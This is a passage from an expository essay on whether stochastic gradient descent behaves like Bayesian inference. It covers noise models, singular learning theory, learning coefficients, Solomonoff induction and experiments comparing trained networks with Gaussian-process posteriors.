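Along a flat valley floor, where L′ is zero, this reduces to 1/T(θ). If one end of the floor is four times as noisy as the other, SGD spends a quarter as much time at the noisier end, although the posterior (with a flat prior) gives both ends the same density.

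The extreme case is common in large networks, which can often fit every training example. With a squared-error loss and no penalty, an exact fit makes every example's slope zero, so every batch's slope is zero too and SGD stops at the first such θ it reaches. The noise therefore disappears at the solutions, although it was supposed to spread the weights across them in proportion to volume. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the slopes never reach zero, but they shrink as the network grows more confident, and the noise shrinks with them.

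Mandt and colleagues assume constant noise only within a small region around one minimum, where it is a reasonable approximation. A theorem about most optima needs the relative probabilities of different minima, which an analysis of one region can't provide. Smith and Le do cover different minima. They show that if training sampled from the posterior, it would end in each minimum with a probability proportional to the total posterior probability in its basin. But this requires the noise to be constant throughout the landscape, and training to run long enough to move between basins.

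### How long is long enough?

Even inside one bowl, the weights need time to spread out. In a direction with curvature a, the effect of the starting point fades over roughly 1/(ηa) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, that is 1,000 steps, or two passes through the developer's 50,000 examples. At the corrected learning rate of 0.004, it is 25,000 steps, or 50 passes. Networks have many much flatter directions, where this takes even longer.

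Moving between bowls takes far longer. In *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, Wang and Zhu (2026) prove that, for Langevin dynamics with even noise and two separate sets of minima, the average time to cross from one set to the other grows as exp(h/T) times a factor that depends on the shape of the starting bowl and of the pass. Here h is the height of the lowest barrier between the two sets. Suppose the barrier is 0.01 in average loss. At the developer's original temperature, exp(h/T) is e²⁰, or about 500 million, and each unit of time takes 10 steps. At the temperature of the true posterior, it is e⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 200 digits. Lowering the learning rate to get the right density therefore makes the time needed to reach that density impractically long.

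Good solutions may lie along a connected valley floor, in which case SGD can drift among them without climbing a barrier. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, finds that with even noise the drift should favour the more degenerate parts of the floor. Neither this result nor Wang and Zhu's yet covers SGD's own noise. Wang and Zhu say that an extension would have to control how the noise changes with the weights, and Larsson says that his methods do not immediately carry over.

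*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) gives an idea of the time needed in a solvable case, Langevin dynamics on "diagonal" networks with no penalty for large weights. In these networks, each coefficient of a linear function is a product of several weights. After a time t, the distribution over weights resembles the long-run distribution under a penalty of strength 1/(2t). The distribution over functions approaches a limit, but the proven bound on its distance from that limit shrinks only as 1/√(log t). Halving the bound requires raising t to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

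These waiting times also show that the order in which we take two limits can change the answer. The long-run density describes the limit as time goes to infinity at a fixed temperature. Large training sets and small learning rates suggest a different idealisation, in which the temperature goes to zero.

Suppose a loss has two equally deep bowls, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 100, and half of the starting points lie on each side of the barrier between them. If time goes to infinity first, the weights cross the barrier over and over, and the wide bowl ends up with 91% of the probability because it has ten times the volume. It keeps this share as the temperature then falls to zero. If the temperature goes to zero first, no run ever crosses, and each bowl keeps 50% however long training lasts, because its share depends on how many starting points lead to it rather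 than on its volume.

Something similar seems to happen in a less artificial model. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) compares Langevin dynamics with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise. In one regime, the zero-temperature limit of the long-run Langevin distribution agrees with the long-time limit of gradient flow. In another, where the loss has many global minima, gradient flow still depends strongly on its starting point after a long time, and the paper's observations suggest that it does not end up at the Langevin limit. This finding is numerical, and whether it holds in general is an open question. But when there are many global minima, a theorist would want to know which one training picks.

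Researchers who use the classical argument today sometimes make this division. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study networks that first memorise their training data and begin to generalise much later. They cite Mandt and colleagues for the claim that Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior often approximates noisy SGD. They then treat which basin the posterior prefers and when SGD moves between basins as separate questions.

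### Adam and falling learning rates

Most developers don't use plain SGD at a constant learning rate. They often lower the rate during training, which lowers the temperature too. If the developer's rate drops from 0.1 to 0.0001, the run starts 25 times too hot, passes through the right temperature when the rate is 0.004, and ends 40 times too cold. By then the weights can no longer cross barriers, so they stay in the basin they were in when crossing became too slow and descend towards its bottom.

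Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the root mean square of its recent slopes. Near a minimum those slopes are mostly noise, so Adam takes larger steps where the noise is weak. This is part of the correction that Mandt and colleagues propose, which is to divide by the noise variance itself. In the example with a steep and a shallow direction, plain SGD's two temperatures differ by a factor of 100. Dividing by the square root of the noise variance reduces this to 10, and dividing by the variance would remove the difference.

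Bayesian calculations can still be informative about networks trained with Adam, even without a derivation for Adam itself. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated the posterior for a small network with attention, the mechanism transformers use to move information between words. The network's task was to copy the previous item in a sequence. They predicted that, with the standard form of attention, the ability to copy would appear abruptly at around 300 training sequences, and they confirmed the transition both by sampling from the posterior and by training with Adam. They treat the posterior as separate from the question of whether an optimiser reaches its peak. Their experiment is good evidence that Adam reached the posterior's dominant solution in this case, but it doesn't show how often Adam would reach each of several solutions that fit equally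 well.

### A Bayesian rule that yields gradient descent

A second argument that SGD is Bayesian doesn't rely on noise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single update rule, the Bayesian learning rule. Levine takes this as a sign that Bayesian learning and SGD are closer than they appear, though he also writes flatly that gradient descent is not Bayesian.

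A simple version of the derivation shows how both remarks can be true. Instead of the exact posterior, the learner keeps a Gaussian distribution q over weights, with centre m and a fixed variance of 1. The learner adjusts m to minimise the free energy, which is now the average of the total loss under q minus the entropy of q. The entropy depends only on the width of q, so it stays constant. The gradient step is therefore

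m ← m − ρ E_q[∇ℓ(θ)]

where ℓ is the total loss, ρ is the step size and E_q is the average over q. To get gradient descent, one replaces that average with the slope at the centre, ∇ℓ(m).

Replacing the average slope under q with the slope at the centre can introduce a large error. If ℓ is θ⁴/4 and m is 1, the average slope is 4, while the slope at the centre is 1. More seriously, fixing the width discards most of what makes a posterior useful. If ℓ is aθ²/2, the true posterior has a variance of 1/a, but q has a variance of 1 whatever a is. Richer versions of the rule also update the width, and some of these lead to optimisers that adapt their steps to each weight.

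In all these single-Gaussian versions, training returns the centre of an approximate posterior, whereas the training-level claim requires a random draw from the exact posterior. A single Gaussian also cannot divide its probability between separate solutions. In the earlier example with 1,000 weight settings, the Gaussian would settle around one group of settings, and nothing in the rule would make that group compute function A in 90% of runs. The derivation explains why an optimiser's formula resembles Bayesian updating, but not how often training reaches each solution.

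### Training on each example once

A third argument concerns large language models, whose developers often train on each piece of text only once. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that in this setting ordinary training already optimises the same objective as Bayesian inference.

Aitchison argues that training on the same examples many times encourages overfitting, because the training loss is lowest when the network gives every observed answer a probability of 1, even if the answers were partly due to chance. Bayesian inference avoids this because averaging over the posterior gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss on new data. But if every training example is new, the slope on each batch is already an unbiased estimate of the slope of the loss on new data, so SGD can minimise that loss directly. On a second pass the estimate becomes biased,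 because the current weights depend on the examples. Aitchison concludes that Bayesian methods should not reduce overfitting or improve calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) in single-pass training. He points out that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training.

The argument is persuasive about overfitting, but it doesn't show that the two methods make the same predictions from the same data. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in a row, a Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely gives the next flip an 80% chance of heads. Suppose SGD instead learns the log-odds of heads, starting from even odds and taking one step per flip on the log loss. It gives 54% with a learning rate of 0.1 and 76% with a learning rate of 1. All three learners are meant to minimize loss on future flips, and they would agree with enough flips and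 a small enough learning rate. After three flips, the Bayesian's prediction still depends on the prior, and SGD's depends on the starting point and learning rate.

Even if SGD and Bayesian inference agreed in the limit, that wouldn't determine which of several equally good networks SGD finds, such as the pump inspector's two-state and three-state memories. Sharing an objective with Bayesian inference doesn't make SGD favor the network with more volume in parameter space. A single pass through the data also leaves less time for the influence of the starting point to fade than any other kind of training does.

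Single-pass training does support the optimality claim. Because each batch is new, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on further data from the same source. If it is low, theorists can apply theorems like Nayebi's, which need only low regret, to whatever tests that data covers.

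## Does singular learning theory connect Bayesian learning with gradient descent?

Mandt and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum, but this is rarely true of large networks. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes the posterior without this assumption, and several researchers have recently tried to extend it to SGD.

### Why networks are singular

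A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and if every small change to the best weights alters the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. For example, if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output.

Suppose a network has two weights in a row, a and b, and outputs ab times its input. If the right answer is always 0, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin. For inputs of size 1, the squared error is a²b². A regular model with two weights might have a loss of a² + b², which is zero at a single point. If both weights range from −1 to 1, a much larger share of settings is nearly perfect in the first model than in the second.

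| Largest loss allowed | Share of settings, regular model | Share of settings, singular model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter cuts the regular model's share by a factor of 100, but the singular model's by only about 7. SLT measures this rate of shrinkage. As ε goes to zero, the volume of the settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is approximately

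V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller difference. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, so it is 1 for the bowl above. For the crossed lines, λ is ½ and m is 2. In general λ is at most d/2, and a lower λ means that nearly perfect settings are more plentiful. Researchers often measure λ in the neighbourhood of one solution, and then call it the local learning coefficient.

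### The free energy of a region

Let n be the number of training examples. The posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−n L(θ)) p(θ) dθ

and the region's free energy is F(U) = −log Z(U). (This is the lowest value that the free energy of variational inference can take for a distribution confined to U.) The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

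Settings contribute little to the integral if their average loss exceeds the best in the region by much more than 1/n. The settings that matter therefore occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), and each contributes about exp(−nL), where L is now the region's lowest loss. Multiplying these and taking the negative logarithm gives

F(U) ≈ nL + λ log n

The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. In a regular model the second term would be (d/2) log n, so every weight would count equally.

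Watanabe proved this formula, with a smaller correction for the multiplicity and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. As Levine states it, the theorem requires the model to contain the true distribution of the data and the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones, aren't analytic. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior's averaged prediction has an expected error on new data of about λ/n, so the theory relates the volume of solutions to how well they generalise.

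### A jump in the posterior

Because n grows faster than log n, the balance between fit and complexity changes as data accumulate. Suppose a simple region, S, has an average loss 0.01 higher than that of a complicated region, C, but its λ is lower by 5. The higher loss costs S 0.01n in free energy, while the lower λ saves it 5 log n. The two are equal when

n / log n = 5 / 0.01 = 500

which gives an n of about 4,170.

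| Training examples | Cost of S's higher loss | Saving from S's lower λ | Posterior odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for S |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for S |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 4,500 | 45 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for C |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for C |

The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The exact point also depends on terms the formula leaves out. If S's prior weight were 148 (e⁵) times as large, the switch would come at about 4,730 examples instead.

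*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss in the generalised posterior with an estimate of regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best attainable. It proves a free energy formula for this posterior, assuming that no possible sequence of events earns more than the optimal expected reward from the same starting point. The assumption holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal policy.

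This result matters for the optimality claim because it implies that a theorem about exact optima could fail even for an ideal Bayesian learner, if the learner had too little data. In the pump example, distinguishing a drip from a rattle saved the agent only 0.005 per inspection. If the extra memory state raised λ by 1, the generalised posterior would favour the two-state memory until about 1,460 inspections.

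### Sample size and training time

All of this concerns a Bayesian learner that recalculates its posterior as examples arrive. SGD progresses by training steps instead, and Watanabe's theorem does not include steps, starting points or learning rates. In the example above, an SGD run that started in C's basin could stay there with 1,000 training examples, although the posterior would favour S by 45 billion to 1.

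Theorists differ on how to relate sample size in Bayesian learning to training time in SGD. Elliott and colleagues treat the number of episodes SGD has seen as the sample size n, and use this to generate predictions to test. Cullen and colleagues don't equate sample size with training time, because the networks they study train on a fixed dataset. A fixed dataset gives a single posterior that doesn't change during training. If that posterior favours the solution that generalises, it does so from the start, so the long delay before a network finds that solution must come from the optimiser.

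Some researchers conjecture that when SGD moves suddenly from one plateau of the loss to another, the posterior has a corresponding jump as n grows. This conjecture, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is hard to test because gradient descent can produce sudden stages for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

Levine describes a case that mathematicians have solved exactly, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. With suitable starting weights and tiny noiseless steps, a network with two such matrices learns each independent component of the task separately. If a component has strength s and the network has so far learned an amount a of it, then (in suitable units of time)

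da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches the component's strength, s. Suppose two components have strengths of 2 and 1, and a starts at 0.001 for both. The network half-learns the stronger one by time 1.9 and the weaker one by time 3.5. If a starts at 0.000001 instead, these times become 3.6 and 6.9. The loss falls in steps whose timing depends on the starting weights, whereas the posterior doesn't depend on starting weights.

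Levine proposes this network as a starting point for connecting gradient descent to the Bayesian theory, and lists the problem as open. Even the definition of λ needs work, because the usual one assumes a local minimum and each plateau lies near a saddle point, where some nearby settings have a lower loss.

### Drifting towards degenerate solutions

Larsson studies what happens after training reaches zero loss. He assumes Langevin dynamics with even noise and asks how the weights move along the set of perfect solutions when the pull towards that set is very strong.

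One of his examples, with loss a⁴b², shows the mechanism. The loss is again zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. Near the line b = 0, the valley of low loss widens as a shrinks, and at a = 0.1 it is 100 times as wide as at a = 1. Noise keeps pushing the weights slightly off this line, to places where the loss slopes down towards smaller values of a. On average the weights drift towards a = 0 at a rate proportional to 2/a, so the drift gets stronger as they approach. Once they reach the line a = 0, they stay on it. The value of λ is ¼ on that line, compared with ½ on the line b = 0.

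This drift resembles the Bayesian preference for a low λ, but it comes from local movement and doesn't require a sample from the whole posterior. Larsson's analysis suggests that the weights end in the most degenerate part of the zero-loss set that they can reach by moving continuously within it, a restriction that the posterior lacks. If every network with a world model lay in one connected piece of that set, and every network without one lay in another, the drift could never take a network from one piece to the other, whatever their volumes.

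Larsson proves that Dirichlet forms, mathematical objects that encode the dynamics, converge separately on each part of the zero-loss set. He does not prove that the random motion itself converges, or that the motions on different parts connect as the example suggests. His λ also comes from the loss on a fixed training sample, while Watanabe's theorem uses the loss on the whole population. If SGD's own noise disappears at an exact fit, as it does with squared-error loss, there may be nothing to drive the drift.

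### A posterior adjusted for accessibility

Late in training, the weights' distance from an earlier position often grows more slowly than the square root of time, the rate for a particle diffusing in open water. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights enter pockets and take a long time to leave.

In their model, the distance grows as

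R(t) ∝ t^(dₛ/2λ)

where dₛ, the spectral dimension, describes how fast the region that SGD has explored expands. So λ measures how much good territory lies nearby, and dₛ measures how quickly SGD can reach it. The two together determine an effective temperature. Within a region where that temperature is roughly constant, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−L/D), where

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

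and ξ is a length scale that sets how far the model averages over small details of the landscape. The density has the form of a tempered posterior, with a temperature that reflects local accessibility.

The derivation assumes large batches, a low learning rate, Gaussian noise and a nearby critical point. It also assumes that SGD settles into a steady state, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify with "if it exists" in the abstract of the conference version. They acknowledge that noisy labels could keep the weights flowing indefinitely, and that the theory doesn't fully cover Adam. Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula applies only within one region at a time, so it isn't enough to compare regions with different values of λ.

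Their experiments give the diffusion model mixed support. In the small language model TinyStories-1M, the distance grew roughly as t^0.33, well below the t^0.5 of ordinary diffusion, and the fit was very good. But because they calculated dₛ from this growth rate and an estimate of λ, their main prediction, that dₛ is at most λ, is equivalent to the exponent being at most ½, whatever λ is. The result therefore confirms that the weights move slowly, but doesn't show that λ is the reason. A more informative finding is that in networks that classify handwritten digits, average λ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights moved.

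To test the link with the posterior, they trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and a posterior sampler ended in each. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did. After they corrected for the temperature with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.009.

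This is encouraging but weak evidence for the training-level claim. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ to make the theoretical distribution match SGD's, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, also moves in small steps and may miss the same regions as SGD. The interpretation also depends on ξ. For a fixed dₛ, the formula has D falling as λ rises if ξ is above 1, as they describe, but rising with λ if ξ is 0.5.

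### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

Most of the other evidence comes from estimating λ in trained networks. Researchers sample weights near a trained solution from a tempered posterior, which multiplies the data's usual weight by 1/log n. The total loss of these samples exceeds the minimum by about λ log n on average, so dividing the average excess by log n gives an estimate of λ. The estimate describes the region where SGD ended up, but it doesn't measure how often SGD ends up there.

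Elliott and colleagues trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. With suitable settings, training went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Next it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each transition, and across 25 networks the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329.

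Elliott and colleagues had predicted both changes from the free energy formula. The rise in λ is particularly useful evidence because regret alone gives no reason to predict it. But the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation suggested by deep linear networks, in which gradient descent learns the strongest or easiest part of a task first and adds complexity later. The timing also depended on how heavily training discounted later rewards. When discounting was weak, the mouse took longer to leave the first phase, and some networks skipped the second phase.

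During the last phase, the estimate of λ gradually fell although the mouse's behaviour barely changed. Internal structure can therefore affect λ without affecting what the network does, so λ could in principle distinguish the pump inspector's two-state memory from its three-state one. Finding out whether SGD favours the smaller memory would still require a separate test.

### Grokking at a fixed sample size

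Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, a delayed switch from memorising to generalising during which λ should fall. They trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 53 hours, 50 + 10 is 7. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate of λ rose to a peak, then declined as accuracy on new examples rose sharply and accuracy on the training examples hardly changed. They estimated λ from training data alone, so its decline could not have come from the network's performance on new examples.

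The decline fits the Bayesian preference for the lower λ when two solutions have nearly equal losses. But training also included a small penalty on large weights, which might have simplified the network on its own.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these do not independently show that the solution that generalises is simpler. With 53 hours and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a generic late-stage solution gives

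λ = ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896

while the formula for memorisation gives at most ½ × 53 × 1,024 = 27,136. The second formula describes a network whose hidden layer is frozen, so the two numbers come from different models and can't settle which solution the full network's posterior would favour. Cullen and colleagues call the late-stage figure a generic reference value, which trained networks may fall below. The evidence that λ declines during grokking therefore comes mainly from the estimates.

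They also say that no complete theory yet connects the posterior with gradient-based training. Elliott and colleagues also call the precise relation an open challenge.

### Solomonoff induction on a budget

Some alignment researchers think the Bayesian picture explains more than this, because it links networks to an ideal method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. A Solomonoff inductor considers every program that a universal computer could run. It gives a program of k bits a prior weight of 2^(−k), discards the programs that contradict the data, and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If a 100-bit program and a 120-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one gets about a million times the weight.

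A network's weights can play the role of a program. Suppose the weights store 1,000 bits. A function that depends on only 100 of them leaves the other 900 free, so it occupies 2^(−100) of the weight space, while one that depends on 120 occupies 2^(−120). A Bayesian learner with a flat prior over the weights would therefore give the first function about a million times the prior probability of the second. The network's fixed size limits how long a program can be and how long it can run, so this would be a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. On this view, training with SGD approximates it using little compute.

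Critics reply that SGD is a different learning algorithm. A Solomonoff inductor considers every program separately, so it can find one however strange the neighbouring programs are. SGD reaches a network through a series of small changes, most of which must improve on the current network. There may be no such path to the simplest solution, in which case SGD will end at a more complicated one that it can reach. Defenders of the link accept that findability matters a great deal and describe the comparison with Solomonoff induction as a first approximation. This gives up the strong form of the training-level claim, because it allows the training path to override volume in determining which solution SGD finds.

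Another objection would apply even if SGD sampled from the posterior perfectly. Watanabe's theorem covers any model that meets its conditions, including models with a foolish bias. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w³ times its input. Every w between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a slope within 0.001 of zero, so the model strongly favours slopes near zero. λ is 1/6 for a slope of zero and 1/2 for any other slope. If a designer changes the slope to 7 + w³, the model will favour slopes near 7 just as strongly. The theorem describes both biases correctly, but it gives no reason to expect either slope in real data. To explain why networks generalise well, one also has to explain why their architectures make useful functions degenerate.

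λ is not the length of the shortest program for a function, though the Solomonoff story can also make it sound that way. When Cullen and colleagues made their networks wider, the final λ grew in proportion to the width, even though all the networks learned the same modular addition and its shortest description stayed the same. Similarly, if a function requires 100 extra yes-or-no settings to be right, its volume shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but in the volume formula that factor is part of the constant c and doesn't affect λ. A λ lower by 5 would outweigh it only with more than 2²⁰ (about a million) training examples. Someone who picked the solution with the lower estimated λ could therefore choose the wrong one, even if they were only predicting which solution the posterior favors.

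## Do trained networks find the functions that random sampling of weights would find?

Experimenters can compare SGD with the Bayesian posterior without a theory of how training moves through weight space. They train a network many times and compare how often SGD finds each function with that function's posterior probability. Researchers at Oxford have published several such comparisons since 2018, which are the main evidence for the training-level claim.

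### Boolean functions of seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses a task small enough to list every input. The network takes seven yes-or-no values and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units and can express almost all of these functions.

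They drew up to ten billion random weight settings, without any training, and counted how often each function came up. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

where N is the number of functions, 2¹²⁸. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function takes up about 1.1% of weight space and the thousandth about 0.001%. If the formula holds all the way down, the volumes span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so. The common functions were also simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of answers.

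For the comparison with training, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 118 of the 128 outputs of a target function. The other ten could take any value, so 1,024 functions fitted each training set. Averaged over many training sets, how often training found a function was close to that function's estimated Bayesian probability, with some scatter. They call this promising evidence and say the question needs much further work.

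They used Adam and a variant of SGD that more often picks examples the network has recently got wrong, because plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task. The match was close when the prior's setting for the spread of the weights was 10, but much worse when it was 1. In separate experiments on images, the variance of the trained weights was about a tenth of what the prior assumed, and using the measured value made their bounds on the error much worse. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than volume alone would.

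### Estimating a posterior with a Gaussian process

With larger tasks, nobody can sample from the posterior by drawing weights until a network happens to fit. A result that Valle Pérez and colleagues use to bound the error of a network drawn from the posterior also shows how hopeless this would be:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, and P(S) is the combined volume of all the functions that fit. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For one network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they calculated a bound of 13.4%. This implies that P(S) was less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so it would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ draws on average to find one that fits.

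The same network had an actual error of 2.3% after training with SGD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%. When the researchers randomised more of the training labels, both the errors and the bounds rose. These results are only indirect evidence that SGD and the posterior choose the same functions, because SGD's errors would also fall below the bounds if SGD generalised better than the posterior.

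The Oxford researchers estimate P(S) and the posterior by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers get wider, because each output is the sum of many small contributions. The architecture and the prior over weights determine how strongly the outputs for any two inputs correlate. Given those correlations, the researchers can use standard formulas to compute the posterior without searching through weight space.

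Suppose the outputs for a training image and a test image each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the training image's correct output is 1. Conditioning on that output gives the test output a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the test output has a 91% chance of being positive. With 100 test images, the experimenter draws all 100 outputs together, keeps only their signs as labels, and records the list of labels as one function.

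This calculation treats the labels as numbers that the network must output. The posterior for noise-free labels keeps every network that classifies the training examples correctly, even one with a training output of 0.01. Under that posterior, the test output in the example would be positive only 80% of the time. Mingard and colleagues use the first kind of posterior for networks trained with squared error and the second for networks trained with cross-entropy. They can calculate the second only with a further approximation, which makes the estimates less accurate.

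The Gaussian process is an approximation for any real network. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it by drawing ten million random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and recording how each one labelled ten digit images. The frequencies of the different labellings agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process. This supports the approximation for untrained networks and ten images, but predicting a posterior after 10,000 training examples is a much harder test.

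### A million trained networks

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million weights. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions could fit the training data. They then ran SGD a million times, drew a million samples from the Gaussian process, and compared how often each function appeared.

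Functions that fit the training data have an average posterior probability of 10⁻³⁰, yet the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the Bayesian samples. For each of these functions, its probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

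They repeated the comparison with other kinds of data and network:

| Task | Network | Training and test examples | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd or even digits | Fully connected | 10,000 and 100 | Mostly within a factor of ten |
| Two groups of clothing | Fully connected; convolutional | 10,000 and 100 | Strong correlation, less close to equality |
| Good or bad film reviews | Recurrent | 45,000 and 50 | Reasonable correlation |
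| Structure in radar signals from the ionosphere | Fully connected | 301 and 50 | Fairly good correlation |

The weaker agreement on clothing may come from the extra approximation used for cross-entropy, since one of the convolutional networks matched more closely when trained with squared error.

Agreement within a factor of ten is remarkable when the probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude. A theorist can rely on this evidence when one kind of function has overwhelmingly more volume than another, but not when the volumes are close. If the posterior odds in favour of networks with a world model are a million to one, a tenfold error still leaves odds of 100,000 to one. But if the odds are only 9 to 1, a tenfold error can reduce the probability of such networks from 90% to 47%.

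The 913 shared functions also provide fewer than 913 independent tests. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates on single images gave good estimates of the functions' probabilities. Suppose a network gets one hard image wrong 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and always labels the rest correctly. If the mistakes are independent, these two error rates determine the probabilities of all four possible functions (28%, 42%, 12% and 18%). Much of the agreement could therefore come from SGD and the Gaussian process often misclassifying the same few images.

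Even so, the method can detect differences that average error hides. The researchers also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs reached functions that the kernel also found, though it might be expected to predict SGD better than a posterior does. Its average test error of 1.69% lies between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. The researchers suspect that the infinitely small steps cause the mismatch in functions. SGD and a Bayesian method may therefore choose different functions even when their test errors are similar.

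### Batch size, optimisers and wrong labels

The agreement was closest when the data strongly favoured a few functions. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits concentrated both distributions on fewer functions and strengthened the correlation between them. To weaken the preference, Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. Training still found the functions that made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at functions that appeared in those samples. The average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% under the Bayesian posterior.

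This fits their argument that volume and accessibility correlate because volumes differ so enormously. When the volumes are closer in size, the local details of the landscape have more influence. A theorist applying the result to a new task therefore needs to know how unequal the volumes are for that task.

Their argument doesn't need SGD to reach its long-run density, and they stopped most runs at the first perfect training score. They compare this to a finding about RNA evolution, where many genetic sequences fold into the same shape. The shapes that random sequences produce most often tend to evolve first, well before any steady state. If networks are similar, the waiting times of Langevin dynamics are less of an obstacle to the training-level claim, but so far this is only an analogy.

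The Gaussian-process estimate doesn't depend on batch size, so if changing the batch size changes which functions training finds, SGD has departed from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues call such departures "second order". They found the following averages with Adam and cross-entropy on the digit task.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
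| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

The second and fourth settings have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. In the simple noise model that ratio sets the temperature, and training with the two settings did find the most common functions with very similar probabilities. With squared error, however, larger batches lowered the test error instead of raising it, so temperature can't fully explain the results.

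The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. Adam and Adagrad, which both adapt the step size to each weight, found functions with nearly the same probabilities. RMSprop and Adadelta, two other adaptive methods, also resembled each other but differed noticeably from the first pair. For all four, the probabilities still correlated well with the posterior. Developers can therefore change which functions they get by choosing the optimiser or the batch size, but in these experiments those choices mostly moved probability among functions that already had large volumes.

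### Changing the prior

A correlation between volume and the results of training doesn't prove that volume is the cause. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues see this as a weakness of the 2018 work and of related papers, including *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023) by Chiang and colleagues, which argues that explaining generalisation doesn't require any bias from gradient descent. The usual networks favour simple functions whatever the spread of their random weights, so researchers couldn't weaken this preference to test its effect.

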